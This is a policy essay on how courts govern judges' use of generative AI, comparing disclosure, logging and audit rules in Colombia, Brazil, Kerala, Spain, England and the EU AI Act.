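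Responsibility also attaches after the judge has signed, and it is little evidence of whose thinking the ruling contains. Andrés Montalbán Losada, a judge in Murcia who uses these tools daily and largely accepts the Spanish rules, makes this point in *Boletín Inteligencia Artificial* (Montalbán Losada, Piñeiro Vilas and Serrano, 2026), published by an association of Spanish judges. He thinks the serious threat is that a judge will keep signing rulings but gradually lose intellectual authorship of them, not that a machine will hand down sentences. The judge loses it almost without noticing, because the software has already selected the sources and ranked the arguments. Such a judge would accept responsibility sincerely. This seems to me the most serious difficulty for the first view, because it concerns honest judges as well as careless ones.

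Making the judge solely responsible can also hide faults in the tool. If one system makes the same mistake in the drafts of two hundred judges, each judge is responsible only for their own ruling, and nobody is responsible for the pattern. Spain's Council has partly conceded this point by auditing the tools, which shows that a court system can examine the software without taking any responsibility away from the judge.

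### Clerks, interns and textbooks

Judges have long relied on other people's drafts without telling the parties which paragraphs someone else wrote. In the ABA Journal's *Who or what is to blame*, Shira Scheindlin, a former federal judge in New York, says that most judges use law clerks for research and ask them for first drafts after discussing each issue, so that the clerk knows how the judge wants to rule. If that is acceptable, it is hard to see why a judge who decides the issues before asking AI for a draft should have to disclose it. According to Law360's *Judges Using AI For Some Tasks, But Cautious About Risks*, several of the 13 early adopters interviewed for the NCSC project treat AI like a judicial intern and delegate only questions to which they already know the general answer.

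But clerks, unlike chatbots, work within the system of appointment, duties and discipline that Giammalva Bonfigli described. A judge can also question a clerk afterwards. When Henry Wingate had to explain his faulty order of July 2025, he could say that his clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, as a "foundational drafting assistant" to synthesise public information about the case (quoted in the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, 2025).

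A chatbot cannot give that kind of account. As Birss noted in his April speech, these systems do not always answer the same question the same way. If a judge asks one a month later why it left out a precedent, it will generate a new answer, which may be plausible but is not a recollection. A saved copy of the exchange would provide some of the information that a clerk's memory provides now. Judges usually cite the comparison with clerks as a reason not to keep a record, but it also supports keeping one.

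Clerks contribute judgment as well as text. Scott Schlegel, an appeal judge in Louisiana, describes in *The Tool Followed My Instructions. My Clerk Understood the Assignment* how he gave a legal AI tool a new case and detailed instructions to verify the parties' authorities, do its own research, summarise the record, build a timeline and only then write a neutral memo that recommended no result. It did all of this well, with no obvious inventions. His clerk then told him, without having been asked to check, that she thought the case was moot, meaning that there was no longer a live dispute to decide. She was right. Schlegel says he may add a mootness check to the tool's instructions.

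People and machines also make different mistakes. Scheindlin has never heard of a judge or clerk making up a case name or a quotation. After twenty years of correcting clerks' drafts, a judge knows to look for weak arguments and missed authorities, but may not think to check whether a convincing quotation is real.

None of this proves that judges must tell the parties when they use AI. The contrast matters mostly once something has gone wrong, since courts rarely question clerks about their drafts, the secrecy of deliberation normally covers clerks' work, and Wingate explained himself only after lawyers had found the errors.

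The comparison with textbooks is weaker, because the losing party can look up the page of a textbook that a judge relied on, while a chatbot's answer exists only in the judge's account. The comparison works well for the purpose Birss has used it for, which is to suggest that clients should not lose the confidentiality of legal advice because their lawyers consulted a secure AI system.

### What recording and disclosure would cost

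Some judges fear that duties to record or disclose AI use would take time and give losing parties something new to contest. The Chubut case is some evidence for this, since one stray line led to an annulment, a reversal and a second round of appeal. An American example suggests that judges who speak openly may also draw unwelcome attention. A federal trial judge told the Wall Street Journal how he had used AI as an adjunct in a Texas election case. In February 2026, an appeals court reviewing a Texas election case of his remarked on the interview in its opinion, although it was not certain that he had been talking about that case, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Fifth Circuit Comments on District Judge's Discussion of Using AI* (2026). The court repeated a senator's warning that AI must not be a substitute for legal judgment. Other judges could reasonably conclude that saying nothing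 is safer.

Braswell opposes mandatory disclosure for a similar reason. She says it "creates a chilling effect" at a time when judges need to try the tools to learn about them. She prefers that judges explain their use voluntarily.

These objections are much stronger against telling the parties than against keeping a log. A court's system can log automatically, without taking the judge's time, and a log that the parties never see gives them nothing to litigate. The English rule that a judge must review, verify and approve every output already takes far more time than a log would. Whether challenges become endless also depends on what courts allow. If a party must show concrete harm, as in Chubut, most arguments about method will fail early. Relying on judges to disclose voluntarily may achieve little, since few of the Brazilian judges who use AI systematically disclose it.

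Disclosure need not be all or nothing, as proposals for lawyers and witnesses in English courts show. The Civil Justice Council, which advises on civil procedure in England and Wales, has rejected a general duty on lawyers to declare AI use, since lawyers remain responsible for their documents. But the Society for Computers & Law's *CJC issues final report on using AI to prepare court documents* reports that the Council wants factual witnesses to declare that AI has not generated or influenced the substance of their statements, and experts to declare their use of AI so that the other side can test their evidence. A judge interpreting a statute is in a position similar to the lawyer's, because others can check the argument without knowing who first thought of it. A judge deciding not to believe the café owner is closer to the witness, because the finding has value only if a particular person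 heard her and formed a view.

### How judges describe their own checking

The first view depends on judges checking what they sign, so how they check matters. Birss now gives each finished judgment to the secure Copilot system and asks it to find internal inconsistencies. He doesn't always agree with its suggestions, but they have led him to clarify wording. He told an audience in May 2026 that clerks could do the same job, but not in seconds. He had not heard of any judge using AI to write an entire judgment. It would be hard to object to Birss's use, because he has already done the reasoning and writing before the tool checks the text.

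Braswell relies more on rules set in advance. She keeps work and personal accounts separate, removes identifying details from her prompts and forbids her clerks to upload sensitive information or delegate core judgment to a tool. She uses a project loaded with the court rules for procedural questions, instructed to answer only from a rule, cite it and indicate when it has no answer. She asks for contrary views to counter bias. She also uses AI to turn legal jargon into plain language when explaining things from the bench to people without lawyers.

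Judges who follow these careful routines are probably safer than judges who don't. But the judges who describe them are volunteers and enthusiasts, and we need experiments, not interviews, to find out whether this kind of checking catches the errors that matter. A routine also protects only the rulings that go through it. Wingate said that every draft opinion in his chambers normally went through several levels of review, including cite-checking tools, but that the July 2025 order was an early draft that had reached the public file without that review.

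## The second view: how the ruling was made must be open to checking

The public learned how Wingate's chambers had drafted his order only because lawyers in the case noticed the errors. People who hold the second view think courts should not have to wait for a visible mistake. They agree that the judge alone must decide the case and answer for the ruling, but they also want someone else to be able to find out what the software did. They disagree about who that should be and how much a court should record.

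### What each body asks for

Margaret Satterthwaite is the UN's Special Rapporteur on the independence of judges and lawyers, an independent expert who reports to member states. In *La inteligencia artificial en los sistemas judiciales* (2025), she argues that everyone has a right to a human judge, and that human supervision of the software often won't be enough to guarantee one. Tools that assist judges are extremely difficult to separate in practice from tools that interfere in their decisions. A summary that leaves out some of the evidence may lead the judge to disregard that evidence, and a tool that rewrites a judgment for clarity may change its legal meaning.

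She also writes of a "myth" of verification. A judge can't look inside a model to see whether flawed or discriminatory data shaped its answer, and a judge who repeats all of the tool's work by hand saves no time.

Her recommendations are milder than this diagnosis. She wants judges to choose the tools themselves, and courts to seek transparency about the assumptions and data behind them. She also wants key information about the systems made public, so that people can challenge them legally and civil society can monitor them. She does not ask for a notice in each ruling or a log. If a court followed her advice, the café owner in the unpaid invoices case could find out about the court's AI system, but not whether the judge had used it in her case.

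CEPEJ asks for much more. Besides the parties' right to know which elements of a ruling AI assisted, it wants logs of the data entered, the model's outputs, its errors and its exchanges with users. It also wants independent technical audits, specific procedures for challenging "AI-influenced" decisions, and equal access for all parties to AI-generated outputs. The guidelines don't specify whether equal access means that a litigant may read the draft the judge received, or only that if the court gives one side an AI summary, it must give it to the other side too.

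In Latin America, policy bodies have focused on the tools. *Inteligencia Artificial en los Poderes Judiciales* (2025), a guide for courts from the Justice Studies Center of the Americas (CEJA), recommends a public inventory of the tools a court system uses and two kinds of published impact assessment. Courts would carry out one during a pilot, before deciding whether to adopt a tool, and the other while the tool is in use, to catch problems the pilot missed. For generative AI, the tests could include comparing outputs with decisions written by people and using standard prompts to measure how often outputs contain made-up information.

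In *Inteligencia artificial en el sistema judicial argentino*, written for the Argentine policy institute CIPPEC, Böhmer, Guillen and Zamarreño (2026) compare eight jurisdictions. They suggest an internal register of systems in use, rules for supplier contracts, and periodic reviews. They also describe external audits as a way to offset developers' technical advantage over the people who must supervise them. They deliberately leave out tools that recommend rulings, so their proposals mainly address software that searches, sorts and anonymises documents.

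Camacho (2025), in *Response to call for inputs for the thematic report on artificial intelligence*, shows why such lists might be needed. She works for Derechos Digitales, a Latin American digital rights organisation that has documented judges and prosecutors using AI in six countries. It found these cases through the press and civil society groups because the institutions had published very little. It could not find the agreements under which public bodies in Colombia and Brazil had licensed software from IBM, OpenAI and a company called Galileo.

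A more technical version of the demand is that courts keep the prompt, the documents the tool retrieved, and the output, and let the parties obtain them. The retrieved documents matter for tools connected to a database of cases. If the output misstates the law on time limits, the prompt may show that the judge asked the wrong question. The retrieved documents may show that the search missed the leading case, or that it found the case and the model misdescribed it. With only the output, the parties could not tell which of these errors had occurred.

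### Which demands a court could meet

| What the court would provide | Who asks for it | What a litigant could learn | Is it feasible now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A notice in the ruling | CEPEJ | Which parts AI helped with | Yes, but it relies on the judge's honesty |
| A public list of tools | CEJA | Which systems the court uses | Yes |
| Logs of prompts and outputs | CEPEJ | Only what the court agrees to release | Yes, for the court's own tools |
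| Independent audits | CEPEJ, Böhmer and colleagues | Whether a tool often fails, if the auditor publishes the results | Yes, with skilled staff and the supplier's cooperation |
| A percentage of AI influence | None of these bodies | Unclear | No, because there is no agreed measure |

A public list is probably the easiest of these. CEJA notes that the US states of Washington and Connecticut require public inventories of their governments' automated decision systems. But a list contains no information about any particular ruling, and it omits chatbots that judges use on their private phones.

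Storing prompts and outputs is technically simple, but it can conflict with data protection. CEPEJ wants contracts with suppliers to require data to be destroyed after a fixed period. A court that hopes to use the record in an appeal would have to set a period longer than appeals take.

One of the safeguards in CEPEJ's guidelines is that courts should use only interpretable models, which reveal how they reach their results internally. Nobody can yet reliably trace this process in large language models, and a chatbot's own explanation of its answer is only more generated text. Read strictly, the safeguard would exclude the models behind all of today's major chatbots, including those that CEPEJ's other recommendations are meant to govern. CEPEJ also says that tools should indicate the source of each statement, a much more realistic requirement.

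The percentage of a ruling's words that AI wrote is a poor measure of its influence, though people who hear that AI helped usually ask how much. If the tool drafts 1,000 words in the café case and the judge rewrites 900 of them, AI contributed 10% by word count. But if the remaining 100 words contain the finding that the owner never paid in cash, a third of the money in dispute depends on them. If the tool wrote nothing and only picked which pages of testimony the judge read, its share by word count is zero, although it may have influenced the judge more than any draft would have.

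People presumably want to know whether the judge would have decided differently without the tool. Researchers can't measure that in a single case, because the same judge can't decide it afresh, but they can compare groups. CEJA describes a study by Kolkman and colleagues (2024) that compared the decisions of legal assistants who did and didn't use an AI system on appeals against traffic fines in the Netherlands. The two groups agreed with each other fairly rarely, which suggests that the tool affected the outcome. When Satterthwaite reported in 2025, a randomised trial in Pakistan was comparing judges who had a purpose-built tool called JudgeGPT with judges who didn't. Such experiments can show that a tool tends to change decisions, but they can't show how much it affected the ruling in the café owner's case.

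### Influence that a party cannot see

The simplest argument for traceability is that people can't contest an influence they don't know about. In Satterthwaite's example, the police identify a suspect with facial recognition software, and a witness then picks the same person out of a set of ordinary photographs. If the prosecution relies only on the witness at trial, the defence has no reason to question the software, even though the software is why the suspect's photograph was in the set.

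AI summaries can work in much the same way. CEJA points out that summarising a document involves deciding which parts matter, which depends on the case. A bank statement may be irrelevant to one claim and decisive in another. If the tool left out a neighbour's testimony that the café owner withdrew 3,000 euros on the day she says she paid, and the judge never went back to the transcript, the judge would write in the ruling that nothing supports her story.

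She could still appeal without knowing about the tool, because her lawyer can point out that the reasons don't mention the testimony. Defenders of the first view are right that many hidden influences leave gaps like this in the reasons. But an appeal court may assume that the judge read the testimony and gave it little weight, as judges are entitled to do. If the court knew that the judge had worked from a summary that left the testimony out, it would have reason to doubt that assumption.

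Supporters also worry that judges may write their reasons to fit a result the software proposed. Judges have always been able to reach a conclusion first and look for arguments afterwards, but a judge who couldn't write a convincing argument sometimes had to reconsider. A chatbot can write passable reasons for either side in seconds, so fluent reasons are now weaker evidence that a judge has worked through the case.

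Satterthwaite relays a related UNESCO concern that judges who defer to a system may start using their reasons to justify not following it rather than to explain their decisions. CEPEJ tries to prevent this by saying that judges need not specifically justify departing from an AI suggestion. This rule would matter more if courts kept logs, since a log would show every departure.

### One error in thousands of rulings

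Probably the strongest argument for keeping records is that a tool's mistake, unlike a judge's, can recur in the rulings of everyone who uses it.

Suppose a country's courts decide 20,000 small debt claims a year with a drafting tool, and in one case in 100 the tool applies a time limit that parliament has since repealed. If judges miss the error, 200 rulings are wrong. If 5% of the losing parties appeal, the appeal courts see ten of these rulings, perhaps in several cities and months apart. Each court corrects what looks like one judge's mistake, and the other 190 rulings stand. More parties might appeal, because a good lawyer would spot a repealed law. But many people with small debts have no lawyer, and if the tool's fault is to leave out evidence, the ruling may show no sign of the error.

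The closest support for this argument in the policy literature comes from Böhmer and colleagues, who say that opacity makes it harder to identify systematic failures and to work out who is responsible for them. They add that biases can become part of court routines and harder to contest. CEJA describes how this could get worse over time. If developers retrain a tool on recent rulings that it helped to produce, the tool learns from its own output and reinforces its original criteria.

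There is no well-documented case of a generative tool repeating one error across thousands of rulings, but older systems show how such patterns are found. Satterthwaite cites COMPAS, a program that some American courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica found that it wrongly labeled Black defendants as high risk at nearly twice the rate of white defendants. The finding is disputed, partly because people define a fair risk score differently, but both the finding and the challenges to it required looking at more than one defendant's score.

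Satterthwaite also mentions the software that assigns cases to judges in Poland. In a single draw, it gave 56 cases to one judge and few or none to others. The government has not published the source code, so a litigant would see which judge got their case but not how the software chose that judge. A Warsaw court has referred questions about the system to the Court of Justice of the European Union.

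In an example closer to the work of judging, Brazil's Supreme Federal Court uses a system called VICTOR to help choose which appeals to hear. Camacho cites research that found VICTOR's case summaries imprecise, although the court relied on them to select appeals. If a bad summary keeps an appeal out, the court never issues a ruling on the merits that might reveal the mistake.

To find a repeated error, someone must be able to identify the rulings in which judges used a certain tool. They may also need to know the version, because suppliers change their products. Böhmer and colleagues stress that without version records nobody can establish which version was in use at a given time or who should answer for a fault. If an update in March caused the mistake about time limits and another in June fixed it, the court would need a list of the rulings drafted with the tool between the two updates.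 A public inventory would not provide that list, and neither would a note on each ruling reading only "prepared with AI assistance".

This argument supports a record that inspectors or independent auditors can search, but it gives little reason to show each party the judge's prompts. Even without a log, courts could catch some repeated errors by testing the tool on sample cases before every update, as CEJA's impact assessments would allow.

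### Judges already ask this of lawyers

Courts increasingly want to know when the people who appear before them have used AI. CEPEJ says procedural rules should require parties to disclose their use of generative AI in preparing a case, with sanctions for those who don't. Supporters of traceability ask why judges should be exempt. A false citation in a lawyer's brief can mislead the court, but one in a judgment can decide the case and mislead later courts.

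The comparison between lawyers and judges is not exact. A lawyer argues for one side and may be tempted to bluff, while a judge has no client and must already give reasons. Lawyers' disclosure also protects the court, while judges' disclosure would protect the parties. Still, the comparison weakens the common excuse that disclosure is too burdensome or too hard to define. If a small law firm can say which documents it prepared with AI, a court can too. CEPEJ is at least consistent here, because it wants both lawyers and judges to disclose.

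### The Colombian judgment T-323 of 2024

The Constitutional Court of Colombia dealt with these issues in August 2024, in the case of the autistic child whose judge had quoted ChatGPT. The mother had brought a *tutela*, a fast procedure for protecting fundamental rights, against the family's health insurer. She won, and an appeal judge in Cartagena upheld the result in January 2023. He asked ChatGPT four questions, including whether an autistic minor is exempt from paying fees for therapy and whether judges should grant a *tutela* in such cases. These two were roughly the questions he had to decide.

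In judgment T-323 of 2024, the Constitutional Court looked at the order of events to determine whether a chatbot had replaced the judge. It accepted that he had decided the case and given legal grounds before he turned to ChatGPT, so it found that the chatbot had not replaced him and that he had not violated due process. The Court did not treat the use of a chatbot as a breach in itself.

The Court then set out principles for the future. Judges and their staff must state clearly that they have used AI, what they used it for, and where in the ruling its results appear, so that the parties can contest those results. They must also verify what the tool gave them and be able to explain where the information came from and why they needed the tool. The Court accepted AI for administrative work and for correcting or condensing texts, but not for creating content, interpreting facts or evidence,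 or resolving cases.

The Cartagena judge's questions seem to fall on the wrong side of that line, since he asked for the legal answer. His ruling stood because he asked after he had decided the case. But as Giammalva Bonfigli has objected, any judge can claim to have decided first. A dated draft from before the chat would support such a claim, although people often make up their minds before they write anything down.

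Still, the Colombian judge had put the prompts and the answers in the ruling, so the Constitutional Court could see what he had asked and how it related to the issues. The Esquel chamber had only one stray line to work with. Disclosure made it possible to examine whether the Colombian judge had reasoned for himself, though it did not prove that he had.

The Court also ordered the Consejo Superior de la Judicatura, which administers Colombia's courts, to issue guidelines, and the council adopted rules in December 2024. According to CEJA, these ban generative AI tools that the judiciary has not enabled. Judges may not use generative AI to assess evidence, scrutinise facts, make value judgments or solve legal problems. They also may not apply the law, give reasons or decide cases based solely on the tool's answers. CEJA's comparison of court policies lists Colombia among those that adopt transparency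 as a principle, but not among the six that adopt auditability and traceability. Colombia therefore relies mostly on judges to be truthful about their use of AI, and does less to make it possible to check whether they have been.

A Colombian ruling from April 2024, before the Court's judgment, shows how far disclosure can help when a court doesn't verify an AI tool's answer. Camacho reports that a criminal appeal chamber in Pereira was exploring whether the victim of a fatal road accident had caused it, so it mattered how much the victim had drunk. The chamber used ChatGPT to convert the victim's blood alcohol concentration into glasses of wine, beer or aguardiente, a strong local spirit, and copied the answer into the ruling without consulting an expert. Disclosing its use of the tool did not make the chamber check the answer, but it let other people notice that it hadn't.

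### Does this put the tools on trial?

The main objection to traceability is that it shifts scrutiny from the decision to the tools behind it. Litigants want to know whether the ruling is right and whether the judge was fair. On this view, courts that start examining prompts will spend their time on software and delay resolving the dispute. A ruling can also be well or badly reasoned whether or not the judge kept a record of how it was made. Chubut's high court reasoned along these lines.

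Supporters of this view reply that courts have never reviewed rulings only on their stated reasons. If the judge in the café case owned shares in the wholesaler's company, a higher court could set the ruling aside even if every sentence in it was correct, because a well-written ruling can hide a defect in how it was made.

That reply works only if a judge's use of AI can be a defect of this kind. Using AI to replace the judge clearly would be, as even the Chubut court accepts, while using it to check spelling clearly would not. Most uses fall between these, and supporters of traceability have not agreed on where to draw the line. CEPEJ wants procedures for challenging "AI-influenced" decisions but does not define the term, which on a broad reading could cover any ruling whose author had searched for case law with AI. A court that adopted those procedures without a definition would invite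 the litigation that opponents fear.

A more sensible approach would separate the duty to keep a record from the consequences of what the record shows. A court can require judges to record their use of AI without making every omission a ground for annulment. T-323 comes close to this, since the Court asked for disclosure but made the validity of the ruling depend on whether the tool had replaced the judge. The objection is much weaker under this approach, because most litigants would never have a reason to argue about the software. It still partly applies to proposals to give the parties every prompt routinely, since most of what they could then dispute would not have affected the result.

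## The third view: the court keeps the record (Brazil, Kerala and the EU)

A court can record how its judges use AI without printing anything in the ruling or giving the prompts to the parties. Brazil, the Indian state of Kerala and the European Union have each adopted a version of this approach. The judge still signs the ruling and is responsible for it, as in England and Spain. If a drafting tool applied a repealed time limit from March to June, for example, someone inside the court system should be able to use the record to find the rulings that judges wrote with the tool in those months.

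This arrangement suits the search for repeated errors. Its obvious weakness is that the courts hold the evidence about themselves.

### Brazil: judges may stay silent, but the system must register

The National Council of Justice (CNJ) supervises the administration of Brazil's courts. Its *Resolução nº 615, de 11 de março de 2025* (2025) took effect in July 2025 and replaced a 2020 resolution designed for the software of that time. Under the new resolution, judges may use large language models to manage cases and support decisions if they direct the tool, check and revise its results, and remain fully responsible for the ruling.

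Under the central rule, article 19, paragraph 6, judges who use generative AI to help write a judicial act may decide whether to mention this in the text, but the court's internal system must automatically register the use for statistics, monitoring and possible audit. Article 33 repeats that the signatory decides whether to disclose AI use in a ruling, but it requires courts to tell lawyers and litigants in plain language when other services rely on AI.

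A clause in article 1 may explain why rulings get special treatment. It sets the goal of making litigants aware of AI use "quando aplicável" (where applicable), provided that this does not harm the efficiency or credibility of judicial decisions. The CNJ seems to have feared that people would trust a ruling less if a note at its foot disclosed AI use. That fear is reasonable, but a critic could answer that courts shouldn't protect their credibility by withholding information litigants would want.

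Article 21 requires case-management systems that use AI to show on their main screen which models and versions they use and when the court last updated the list. Courts must review the list at least once a year and whenever a model changes significantly. When software generates a product automatically, the system's usage logs must also carry a clear label showing that AI was involved. If a Brazilian court's own tool drafted the reasons in the café case, the log would contain this label even if the ruling never mentioned AI.

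This partly provides the version records that Böhmer and colleagues asked for. However, the screen shows only the current models, and the resolution doesn't require courts to keep the old lists or include the version in each label. An inspector looking for the rulings from March to June would need one or the other. A court could easily add the version number to the label.

### Tools that Brazilian judges buy themselves

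In Brazil, judges should preferably use tools that the court provides and monitors. If the court offers no AI system tailored to judicial work, judges and staff may subscribe to a commercial one. They must take training, and the company may not train its models on their data. They may not give the tool sealed material unless they first anonymise it or protect it by other technical means.

A court's system can't automatically register what happens in a private account, so article 19, paragraph 7 relies on reporting. Judges who buy a tool, and managers whose staff use one, must inform their court about its use. The courts compile these reports for a national committee on AI in the judiciary, which uses them for a public catalogue of tools. The reports therefore probably need only describe the tool and what people use it for. The court might know that the judge in the café case had a subscription,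 but not what role the tool played in that ruling.

Judges also may not use private tools for anything the resolution classifies as high-risk. Its annex includes assessing evidence and drawing conclusions about how a legal rule applies to particular facts in that class. Summarising documents is low-risk, and so is producing text to help with drafting, as long as the judge supervises the work, settles the final version and gives the instructions, especially on the merits.

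So a judge breaks the rule by asking a private chatbot whether the claim on the first invoice came too late, but not by telling it that the claim came too late and asking for a paragraph explaining why. The chatbot might return almost the same paragraph in both cases, so only the prompt would show which the judge had done.

### The prompts may not survive

Under article 20, point IX, AI systems that courts buy from suppliers must protect privacy by design and by default, including "a possibilidade de não-armazenamento ou eliminação do histórico de perguntas e prompts" (the possibility of not storing, or of deleting, the history of questions and prompts). This is in tension with article 19, which requires courts to keep a record that an auditor could use, because that history is the record's most informative part.

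The two rules can coexist. Paragraph 6 requires courts to register that a judge used AI, which they can do without keeping the prompts, and point IX requires an option that a court may leave switched off. A court could also keep the prompts on its own servers and make the supplier delete its copies, which would protect litigants from the supplier and still allow an audit, but the resolution doesn't require this. Its rules on training data are stricter. Courts must generally keep copies of the datasets behind important versions of their models, and even a court that can't store them all for long must keep each for at least a year after it falls out of use. The resolution sets no minimum period for keeping the logs of what judges did.

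The easiest record for a court to keep is a list of rulings that carry an AI label. An auditor could sample the labelled rulings, compare their error rate with that of the others, and find every ruling that a faulty tool had helped to write. But the auditor could not tell whether a particular judge had asked the tool to draft the ruling or to decide the case. In the Chubut case, such a label would only have confirmed what the appeal chamber already believed.

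According to the minutes of its meeting on 7 November 2025 (CNJ, *Ata N. 2395889*, 2025), the national committee has at least asked a working group to present, at the next meeting, proposed guidance on using prompts, as part of a plan for continuous monitoring. The minutes do not mention whether the guidance would cover storing prompts.

### A catalogue that courts neglected

Sinapses is the platform on which Brazil's judiciary stores, tests and audits AI models. Courts must register every AI system there, including those still in development, and add a public summary of the impact assessment for high-risk systems. The CNJ must also publish a list of the systems on its website, with a plain description and risk level for each. This list is close to the public inventory that CEJA recommends, and the café owner could use it to see which tools her court has.

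The committee's minutes record "baixa adesão ao Sinapses" (low take-up of Sinapses) by the courts. The committee decided to reconsider the platform's role and asked for a proposal with a technical diagnosis and new objectives. Two days before the meeting, it had sent courts a circular asking them to list their AI projects within ten days, a request that a well-kept register would have made largely unnecessary.

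The resolution had applied for only about four months, and courts had a year to bring existing projects into line, so this doesn't show that the scheme failed. But registering a system takes one entry and some updates, and anyone can notice a missing entry. If courts were slow to register systems, there is some reason to doubt that they were reliably logging each AI-assisted draft, which outsiders can't easily check.

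This matters because the register is supposed to make up for judges not disclosing their use of AI. Motta's headline describes the lack of transparency as a gap, but the resolution does not require judges to disclose AI use in their rulings, and many do not do so systematically. The CNJ could answer much of the criticism by publishing the number of AI-labelled rulings in each court. Article 1 already calls for public reports with clear indicators, and a count would not expose any judge's deliberations.

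The bar association, prosecutors and public defenders may read audit and monitoring reports. If there are signs that a system violates fundamental rights, bodies such as the bar and the prosecution service can also consult its impact assessment and petition the committee to consider an audit. They and representatives of civil society sit on the committee and may speak, but only members from the CNJ, the courts, and the judges' schools and associations may vote. The federal government's legal office asked for public lawyers to have a place in the impact assessments and on the committee, but the committee deferred the request to a later revision.

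The committee monitors breaches "sem caráter disciplinar" (without a disciplinary character), although it may refer its findings to the body that can act on them. This makes the scheme less punitive than it first appears. It may also make the record more accurate, since judges have less to fear from truthful entries.

### Kerala: a ban and a record together

In July 2025, the High Court of Kerala, in southern India, issued a stricter policy for the state's district judiciary, the courts below it. Bar and Bench's *In a first, Kerala High Court issues policy for use of AI* lists its ten guidelines. Judges may not use AI "to arrive at any findings, reliefs, order or judgment under any circumstances". They may use only tools that the High Court or the Supreme Court has approved, a restriction similar to Spain's, and must avoid other cloud services such as ChatGPT. They must verify every legal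 citation, even from approved databases, and a qualified translator or a judge must check every machine translation.

The eighth guideline requires courts to maintain "a detailed audit of all instances" in which they use AI. Each record must include the tool used and the human verification process. "Audit" here means a record that the court keeps, and none of the ten guidelines names anyone who must examine it.

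Kerala bans judges from using AI for decisions, but a record is still useful because they may use it for legal research, translation and routine administration. The first two can influence a case before the judge starts writing. A judge in the café case could use an approved tool to look for precedents on time limits, and the record would then have to show how the judge verified them. If the entry read "checked each case in the law reports" and one of the cases did not exist, the entry would be false or the check careless. An inspector could establish this far more easily than whether the judge had delegated the reasoning. Brazil's label shows that AI was involved but not what the judge did next, so an inspector could not make the same check from it.

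Kerala's ban also makes breaches easier to prove. The Chubut judges spent pages on how much of section IV might have come from a chatbot. Under the ban, the amount would hardly matter, because a judge may not produce any part of a judgment that way. According to a Universidad de los Andes database entry on Kerala's *Policy Regarding Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in District Judiciary*, the policy is mandatory and violations can lead to discipline. The policy does not address whether the judgment itself would stand.

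Kerala also requires anyone who notices an error in an approved tool's output to report it promptly to the Principal District Court, whose judge forwards it to the High Court's IT department for a safety review. This procedure depends on someone noticing the error, but if one judge reports that a research tool still cites a repealed statute, for example, the department can warn the others.

### Private accounts in Kerala

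India TV's *Kerala High Court bans AI use in judicial decisions* (2025) reports that the policy covers all forms of AI, from chatbots to legal research databases, on both court and personal devices, wherever and whenever people use them. The policy therefore applies to a judge who uses ChatGPT on a private phone.

However, the chat would appear in the record only if the judge entered it, which would mean writing down their own disciplinary offence. The record would probably list all the harmless uses but omit those that most worried the High Court. Someone reading a page with no entries couldn't tell whether the judge had avoided AI or hidden its use.

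Brazil's tolerance may make judges more open about using AI. They are allowed to subscribe to a chatbot, and their reports go to a body without disciplinary powers, so they have less reason to conceal that they use one. If so, Brazil gets this openness by permitting drafting that Kerala considers too dangerous to allow. Finding out which system has the more complete record would require comparing each with independent evidence, such as anonymous surveys of judges and clerks.

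A strict ban can also become less effective if judges find the permitted tools too limited. A judge with a heavy caseload and no approved drafting tool is as tempted as before to use an unapproved one, and now has more reason to hide it. This is a guess about behaviour, and a ban will also deter some judges who would otherwise have tried a chatbot.

In *Bench and Bot*, Jhalnia (2025) objects that the policy binds the district courts but not the High Court that wrote it. If the wholesaler appealed, the case could go from a trial judge who had to record every use of AI to judges with no such duty under the policy. The difference is hard to justify by risk, because a false precedent in a High Court judgment can mislead every court below it.

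India may end up with one set of rules for all its courts. In June 2026 the Supreme Court of India invited comments on draft regulations in *Seeking views/suggestions of all stakeholders and the general public* (2026), and it later extended the deadline in *Extension of time for submission of views/comments by stakeholders* (2026). Chambers' *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Courts* explains that the regulations would cover the Supreme Court, the High Courts and the lower courts. Courts would have to keep an AI Register, which, according to Bar and Bench's *Lawyers can use AI if...Supreme Court releases draft regulations*, would record approved tools, their purposes, audit findings and any conditions on their use. The register would resemble Sinapses more than Kerala's record, because it would list the tools rather than each occasion on which a judge uses one.

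The draft also requires audits at least once a year, which must be done in-house. Courts could not give source code, algorithms or datasets to a private firm for an audit off the premises. This protects confidential material, but courts would be auditing tools they had approved. Chambers doubts that courts have the technical capacity for this, and cites a February 2026 report for the UN Development Programme that found AI adoption in Indian courts largely ad hoc and poorly documented. Chambers also criticises a separate disclosure duty in the draft, which seems broad enough to cover routine and low-risk uses.

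### Which court tools the EU treats as high-risk

The EU's AI Act, a general law on AI from 2024, regulates AI systems as products. It places most of its duties on the provider, which supplies an AI system, and fewer on the deployer, here a court that uses one. The heaviest duties apply to systems it classifies as high-risk. Under point 8 of its Annex III, these include systems intended to help a judicial authority, or someone acting on its behalf, research and interpret facts and law and apply the law to the facts. A product sold to courts for analysing evidence and drafting reasons falls in this category, but one that books hearing rooms does not.

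There is an important exemption. As Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out in its marked-up text of the amended Act, article 6(3) removes a system from the high-risk class if it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, including by not materially influencing the outcome of decisions. This applies if the system meets any one of four conditions, illustrated here with court tasks:

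- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting incoming documents by type.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already completed, such as the wording of a finished judgment.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and is not meant to replace or influence the earlier human assessment without proper human review. A tool that compares a judge's past sentences with the court's usual range might qualify.
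- It performs a preparatory task for an assessment, such as indexing a case file.

The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people.

Summaries are hard to classify. Summarising testimony prepares the judge to assess it, so the fourth condition seems to cover it. But in the café case, a summary that left out the neighbour's account of the cash withdrawal could have decided who won 3,000 euros. Article 6(3) can be read as exempting any tool that meets a condition, or as keeping a tool high-risk if it materially influences the outcome, whatever condition it meets. The second reading fits the purpose of the exemption better, but the wording also allows the first. Brazil's annex contains similar exceptions for preparatory tasks and for improving finished work, and goes further by classing text that helps with drafting as low-risk.

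The European Commission was supposed to clarify article 6 by 2 February 2026, but its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) appeared on 19 May. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, notes in its guide to the rules that the draft covers the administration of justice and interprets the exemption with examples. The law firm Cuatrecasas reports that classification depends on a system's intended purpose, and that human involvement does not keep a system out of the high-risk class. A supplier therefore can't escape the duties by pointing out that a judge always has the last word. The Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) acknowledges that the guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

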